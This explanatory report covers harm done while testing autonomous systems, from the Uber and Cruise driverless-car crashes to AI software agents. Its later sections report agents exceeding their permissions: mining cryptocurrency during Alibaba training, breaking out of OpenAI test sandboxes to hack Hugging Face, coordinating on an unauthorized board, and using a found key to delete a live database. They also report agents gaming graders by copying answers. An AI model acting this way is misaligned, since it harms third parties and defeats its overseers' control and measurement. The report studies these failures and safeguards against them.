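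Uber had turned off the car's factory-installed automatic braking while its own software was driving, and relied on the operator to brake in an emergency, but she was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and too little protection against the inattention that automation encourages. Uber had earlier reduced the crew in each test car from two people to one.

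Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed on a small scale in Pittsburgh that December. Two years later it agreed to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora, another developer.

Google's data centers have an automatic backup, but Uber's test car relied on a person to notice the danger and react within seconds, after long periods when nothing had gone wrong. As the software improves, the safety driver has to act less often, which makes it harder to stay alert.

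### What simulators and closed tracks miss

Developers can test dangerous situations in a simulator or on a closed track without endangering the public. Paoletto reports that when Waymo expands, it runs closed-course trials and then phased tests on public roads. A simulator can also repeat rare events thousands of times, much as a behavior policy can sample them more often than the target policy would.

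Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with their software. Waymo reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software avoids many deadly human errors, such as speeding. But a set of crashes caused by people can't include a failure that only software would produce. Engineers can add such a failure to a simulator or stage it on a test track only if they have thought of it.

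On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a company owned mainly by General Motors. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. This sequence of events would have been hard to anticipate.

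Cruise's designers intended pulling over as the safe response, but it was dangerous with a person under the car, a state they hadn't planned for. Like the cautious policy in Wendl and colleagues' method, it had to be safe from every state.

The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, saying that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision. In 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million federal penalty over incomplete crash reports, and it later admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

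Kalra and Paddock recommend simulation and other alternatives because road testing alone would take too long. But they warn that even these methods may not establish that a car is safe before the public uses it. They therefore suggest pilot programs in which developers, insurers, the government and consumers share liability, and regulations that change as evidence accumulates.

### Lives lost while waiting

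Delaying driverless cars also leads to more deaths if the cars would have been safer than the people driving in the meantime. In 2017, Kalra and her RAND colleague David Groves modeled US road deaths under 500 possible futures. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of those futures.

| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
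| Safety at introduction | 10% better than the average human driver | Nearly perfect |
| Time until they drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early scenario, the cars become about 90 percent safer than human drivers by 2035. Early introduction saved more lives in the long run in all 500 futures, and in the short run in most of them. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports the researchers' estimate that early introduction would save thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

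Part of the benefit comes from starting earlier, and part from the assumption that cars improve faster when they drive more on public roads. If developers could make the same progress in simulators, they could get the cars close to perfect sooner without exposing the public, and fewer people would die because of the wait. The dates in the scenarios are also assumptions rather than forecasts, and consumers could not actually buy such cars in 2020.

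Kalra's two studies are also in tension. A rule that allowed cars on the road once they were 10 percent safer than human drivers would require knowing when they had reached that level. By the formula in the 2016 report, confirming from deaths that such a car is safer than human drivers would take about 51 billion miles, with about 500 expected deaths. Americans drive that far in around six days, so the answer would come quickly once the cars were everywhere. But if the cars turned out to be 10 percent more dangerous than human drivers, about 56 more people would have died over that distance than with humans driving. Kalra acknowledges that there is no accepted method for telling when a car has reached a given level of safety.

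The researchers don't recommend releasing cars as soon as they are slightly better than average. A crash could cause a backlash that halts the industry, and Kalra thinks the right time is probably between that point and near-perfection. RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse was then president of Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company he had co-founded, and says neither he nor his employers influenced the report.

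### People who never agreed to the test

A count of lives saved doesn't show who takes the risk or whether they agreed to it. Passengers can refuse a robotaxi. The women in Tempe and San Francisco had no such choice, because a pedestrian can't opt out of the cars on the street. Medical researchers normally need consent from a patient, or from someone acting for the patient, before they try an unproven treatment.

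Human drivers also impose risks on others without their consent. States license teenagers, who learn by driving among other people, and Kalra compares early driverless cars to these new drivers. But a teenager's weaknesses affect how one car is driven, while a fleet may run the same software in every car, so a single flaw can lead many cars to make the same mistake. The three Waymo cars that entered the same construction closure are an example.

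A lower average death rate can also hide a shift of risk from one group to another. If human drivers killed 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians over some distance, and driverless cars killed 60 occupants and 30 pedestrians over the same distance, switching to driverless cars would cut total deaths by 10 percent but raise pedestrian deaths by half. The company and its passengers would get most of the benefit, while people who had never bought a ride would bear more of the harm.

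Waymo's record on surface streets does not show a transfer of injury risk to pedestrians or cyclists. Waymo reports 93 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86 percent fewer that injured cyclists than it estimates for human drivers. The objection is stronger against a program with little evidence of safety, such as Uber's in 2018, because the first people exposed to a new car face its least-tested version and most of the benefit goes to people who use the roads later.

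Since nobody can ask every pedestrian, public agencies decide on their behalf by granting or withdrawing permits. Agencies can do this well only if companies tell them what happened, which Cruise failed to do. IIHS found that only Waymo disclosed how many miles its cars had driven without a human driver. People who share the road with other companies' driverless cars therefore can't find out how often those cars crash per mile.

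## Software agents: harm to live systems in training, testing and use

A software agent is a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files and use websites. Developers train it partly by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task, such as fixing a bug, a program checks the result and assigns a reward, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. A driverless car has to use public roads before anyone can measure how dangerous it is. Developers seem able to avoid this problem with software agents by confining each agent's damage to a separate computer.

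Developers train and test agents in a *sandbox*, an isolated computer that they can delete and recreate after each attempt. If an agent erases every file in its sandbox, the developer can restore it in a few seconds. The sandbox therefore provides the resets that much of learning theory assumes, and it prevents harm outside it as long as the isolation holds. In 2025 and 2026, the isolation failed during both training and testing. In everyday use, many agents have no sandbox and work directly on people's files.

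### Computing power diverted during training

Alibaba's ROME is an open-source agent for programming and similar work. Its technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes giving each task its own sandbox, with separate limits on network access, so that an agent that crashed or damaged its files would not affect other tasks on the same machine.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach the company's internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected an outside attacker or a configuration error, but the violations recurred across several training runs. The team then compared the times of the alerts with the training records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. They also found in the logs that the agent had started the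 actions that caused the traffic.

The agent used graphics processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency, and in one case it opened an unauthorized connection to a computer outside Alibaba's network. None of its tasks included or required these actions. The harm fell mainly on Alibaba. The mining took capacity away from training, raised costs and exposed the company to legal and reputational risk. Engineers can stop a mining program and close a connection, but they can't recover the processor time. In its account of the incident, the team doesn't report how much processor time was lost.

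The logs are good evidence that the agent took these actions, but weaker evidence of why it took them. The team describes the actions as side effects of tool use under reinforcement learning, but does not show that mining ever earned the agent a higher reward.

The first warning came from the firewall, not from the training metrics. Those metrics track reward, and a reward for completing tasks doesn't fall when an agent also wastes electricity. Alibaba needed to measure harm separately from reward, as a constrained Markov decision process does.

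The team then searched its logs for other unsafe behavior and wrote requirements for the agent, including a ban on irreversible operations without explicit authorization. It built a system that adds hazards to ordinary tasks, such as a coding task where changing a protected system file might look like a quick way to finish. The team also produced example runs that avoided these hazards, for later training. Training on these runs should make harmful actions less likely, but it doesn't make the sandbox better at containing the ones the agent still attempts.

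### A test with safeguards switched off

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security weaknesses in software. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that it disabled certain safeguards "so that the results reflect a model's true capabilities". A model that refuses to attack software scores low however skilled it is, and OpenAI needs to measure that skill to decide what protections the model requires. In policy evaluation terms, the target policy was the unrestricted model, and a safer behavior policy that never attempted an attack would have produced no data on attacks.

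The missing safeguards greatly increased the danger. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a later experiment on how often a model compromises systems outside its task during ExploitGym. Using ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could reduce this rate by a factor of more than 100.

But some of the missing protection would not have affected the measurement. OpenAI has monitors that read an agent's written reasoning and alert staff to dangerous behavior. A monitor that only watches doesn't lower an agent's score on legitimate work. OpenAI used these monitors on many training runs but not on these tests. It later found that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

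The measurement also suffered. ExploitGym is supposed to test whether an agent can exploit a particular weakness, but many agents looked for the answers instead, and a grader that accepts copied answers can't be used to distinguish skill from cheating. Most of these agents already had the correct answer by cheating, but kept going because they had read a public description of the test and believed that the grader would also check their method. OpenAI's version didn't check it, so breaking into Hugging Face didn't improve their scores.

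Very hard tasks contributed much of the danger. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may be impossible. Agents coordinated through an unauthorized message board, and 93 percent of the tasks they discussed there were among the 198. Removing an impossible task reduces the risk without losing any information about skill. But nobody knows which tasks are impossible, and a first solution to a very hard but possible task would be among the most informative results of the test.

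Training had also rewarded similar behavior. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI found that attempts to probe systems outside the assigned task became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model.

### The damage at Hugging Face

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before it knew whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reports unauthorized access to internal datasets and credentials but no evidence of tampering with public models. OpenAI later reported that the agents ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets, downloaded four private code repositories, and copied some private data to public locations. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*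 (2026) cites Hugging Face's statement that the intruders accessed five customer datasets.

The agents also used a customer's account on a storage service that OpenAI doesn't name, and took over a customer's application running on Modal, a cloud computing platform. OpenAI had to rebuild part of its own research infrastructure, but says its customers' data and services were unaffected.

Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised servers and made the stolen credentials useless by replacing them. It can't do the same for private data, because deleting a public copy doesn't remove copies that someone has already downloaded. The company, which had never agreed to take part in the test, also had to spend staff time on the investigation, bring in outside specialists and advise its users to replace their access keys.

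OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In late May, an internal team noticed unauthorized internet access and activity on a message board. On June 27, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym test, but the responders on duty advised that the test didn't need to stop. On July 4, the agents' activity knocked out an internal software service. OpenAI repaired the service and restarted the tests on July 7, and agents were on the internet again the next day. The company linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on July 20, four days after Hugging Face made the intrusion public.

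On June 27, OpenAI staff let a test continue because nobody had yet shown that it was dangerous. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This will sometimes interrupt harmless research.

In response, OpenAI shut down the internal model and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In late August it was still holding back its largest planned training run. It reports significant costs and delays to its research.

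The research organizations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page independent analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. The account of the missed warnings in May and June therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The California Office of the Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from the company's "unsafe experiments". This is a legal version of the argument for counting harm separately, since the party that wants the test results doesn't bear all the damage.

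The state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and of creating a public nuisance, which under California law means interfering with rights that a community shares. Xinhua reports that the state wants the court to stop the alleged practices, make the defendants surrender any profits from them, and award $2,500 for each proven violation by each defendant. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

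*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable". The warnings in May and June support that claim, although OpenAI says the agents relied on previously unknown software flaws. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson objects that the lawsuit singles out one company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Even if the problem is common, the state can ask whether OpenAI took reasonable precautions against it.

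### Deleted files and what brought them back

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude had deleted a year of constitutional law lectures and his current syllabus while he was at lunch (quoted in Karpenko, 2026, *Чикагский профессор рассказал, как его подставила нейросеть Claude*). Baude had asked Claude to renumber some pages, according to *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026). He recovered the files because Dropbox had kept earlier versions where Claude couldn't reach them.

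Jer Crane, founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, wrote that in April 2026 a coding agent ran into a problem during routine work in a test environment. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage that held the company's live database. The deletion took nine seconds. It also erased the backups, which were in the same storage, and the most recent copy Crane could restore himself was three months old. The hosting company, Railway, later recovered the data. Railway's website already delayed deletions so that customers could cancel them, but the agent had used an older route with no delay. Railway then added a delay to that route.

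People can also be wrong about where an agent's actions will take effect. Cross describes a case from September 2026 in which a user told Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to change only a test copy of a project. The agent deleted about 48,000 real files in 103 seconds. The cause was a Windows feature that makes one folder lead to another, so the test copy was not as separate as it looked. At that rate, a user who noticed the mistake after ten seconds would have lost more than 4,000 files.

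An agent trying to fix a mistake can do more damage than the mistake did. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that the agent mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it while trying to undo an error.

These accounts can't show how often agents delete data by mistake. They became public because someone chose to share them, and no one has published a matching count of the tasks that agents completed without losing data.

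They do show that the same command can be reversible on one computer and final on another. **Whether an action is reversible depends on the system around it as well as on the action.** Moldovan and Abbeel's rover had to find a way back through craters that nobody could move, but the owner of a computer can build one in advance:

- A backup preserves the earlier state, provided that the agent can't delete the backup as well.
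- Restricted permissions keep the agent away from data it doesn't need, as a narrower access key would have done at PocketOS.
- A delay between the command and its effect gives a person time to cancel it.

### Classes for actions that people may need to undo

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose that developers label each of an agent's possible actions by what recovering from it would require. Their scale, Reversibility Classes, runs from R0 to R4.

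| Class | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Actions that change nothing | Reading a file |
| R1 | Changes that the user can reverse exactly | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
| R2 | Changes that leave a small difference the user accepts | Creating a database table whose removal leaves an empty internal table behind |
| R3 | By default, destructive changes within a closed system | Deleting stored records |
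| R4 | Includes sending information to outsiders, and any action the system doesn't recognize | Posting a public message |

An action qualifies as R1 only if a complete record of the earlier state exists, the user can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. These conditions separate some of the incidents above that otherwise look alike. Baude could restore his files himself. Crane eventually got his data back, but only with Railway's help, so the deletion would not count as R1. At Hugging Face, agents copied private data to public places, which no backup could have undone.

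The classifier also bases the label on the specific command, because the same database tool can both read and erase records. By default, it requests a person's approval for R2, R3 and R4, and leaves the program's usual permissions in force for R0 and R1. A developer can lower an action to R1 by arranging a backup, but the system must confirm that the backup exists before the action runs. The classifier doesn't create the backup or check that it would work.

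The classes don't measure how serious the harm would be. A wrong payment that the bank later refunds may still leave someone unable to pay the rent that week.

Choosing the right label is harder than it looks in the table, so developers can't treat the labels as settled facts. Waghmare and Sufi labeled 536 tools, and Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 with help from an AI system. Of the 148 he rated, he gave 75 the original label, 67 a higher class and 6 a lower one. Part of the disagreement was about whether outsiders might notice a change and who could reverse it. The disagreement may be smaller across the whole list, because the sample deliberately included every tool in R1 and R2.

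### Undoing a change after other people have built on it

Waghmare and Sufi also tested what happens when someone else makes a change before the user can undo the agent's mistake. In one test, an agent edited a text file, then another writer changed it. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased the later work. Merging the versions kept the later work if the two changes were in separate paragraphs, but left the conflict unresolved if they overlapped.

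The same problem arose in a database, where deleting a table that the agent had created restored the earlier state exactly but destroyed a row that another user had since added. Return policies like the rover's test only whether the agent can reach the earlier state. On a shared system, returning to that state can itself do damage, and the risk grows the longer a mistake goes unnoticed.

### Knowing when not to act

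Backups and approvals matter less if an agent recognizes on its own when it should stop. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AGENTABSTAIN* with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated computer systems. In one task of each pair, the agent should do what the user asks. The other has a single change that makes acting wrong, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or two contradictory records, so the agent should refuse or ask a question.

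An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always acts scores zero, and so does one that always refuses. An agent that ignored the content and acted at random with probability p would succeed on a pair with probability

p × (1 − p) ≤ 1/4.

Liu and colleagues tested 17 models, once on each task. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5 percent of the pairs right, and 13 models got fewer than half. Models that were better at completing tasks were not reliably better at stopping when they should. Models released since then may do better, but the result gives no reason to expect restraint to improve automatically with skill.

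Some agents stopped too late, which Liu and colleagues call post-hoc abstention. An agent asked to cancel a flight and book another might cancel the original before checking whether a suitable replacement existed, then tell the user that it couldn't complete the request. The user would be left with no flight. Checking first would have carried almost no risk, since looking up flights is an R0 action.

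An agent can also avoid harm without recognizing any danger. If a broken tool stops it from canceling the flight, the booking survives, but the same agent might cancel the flight once someone repairs the tool. For tasks that change something, Liu and colleagues therefore require the agent both to leave the critical action undone and to explicitly refuse or ask for clarification. They also report how often an agent abstains correctly in pairs where it completed the ordinary version. This helps to separate restraint from inability, since a weak agent could otherwise look safe until an upgrade made it capable of doing damage.

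### The price of asking first

If agents can't reliably tell when to stop, a person can approve their actions, but every request takes time and attention. Waghmare and Sufi estimated this burden by applying different approval rules to 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 29 runs, they could link a successful attack on the agent to a particular action. Another 1,209 runs contained no attack.

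| When the agent has to ask | Attack actions that would trigger a request | Requests in the 1,209 harmless runs | Requests per harmless run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only before high-severity actions | 9 of 29 | 1,087 | 0.90 |
| Before any action that changes something | 18 of 29 | 1,895 | 1.57 |
| Reversibility classes, with a check for possible data leaks | 29 of 29 | 1,904 | 1.57 |

The reversibility rule caught 11 more attacks than the rule against unapproved changes, with only nine more requests. All 11 depended on treating a visit to a web page as a possible way to leak data. When the researchers treated such visits as ordinary reading, the reversibility rule caught 18 attacks, the same number as the other rule. The recordings also can't show whether a person would have refused the harmful requests.

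People may stop reading requests that are nearly always harmless. If one run in 1,000 contained an attack, a reviewer would see about 1,570 harmless requests for every attack. Safety drivers in test cars face the same difficulty.

A request is worth making if the loss it prevents is larger than the cost of the interruption:

chance of a serious mistake × chance that the person catches it × size of the loss > cost of asking.

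Suppose one in 10,000 of an agent's deletions would destroy work worth $20,000, a reviewer catches half of these mistakes, and each approval request costs 50 cents of the reviewer's time. Asking for approval prevents an average loss of $1 per deletion, which is more than the request costs. If a reliable backup reduces the loss to the $200 it takes to restore the files, asking prevents an average loss of only one cent. The backup makes most of the requests unnecessary, so the reviewer can concentrate on actions that no backup could reverse.

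Delaying an action takes even less human attention, because nobody has to do anything unless something goes wrong. But some payments and repairs can't wait, and delaying a deletion keeps sensitive data in storage for longer.

OpenAI found that agents in training were especially likely to probe their surroundings when expected tools or internet access were missing or not working. Restricting an agent's access can therefore encourage the behavior it was supposed to prevent, if the restriction makes a task impossible and training rewards only finished tasks. OpenAI is now expanding its use of graders that reward an agent for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

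Restrictions can also hinder people repairing the damage. Hugging Face tried to analyze its records of the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. The company instead ran an open-weight model on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the records from leaving its systems. It advises other companies to choose and test such a model before they need one.
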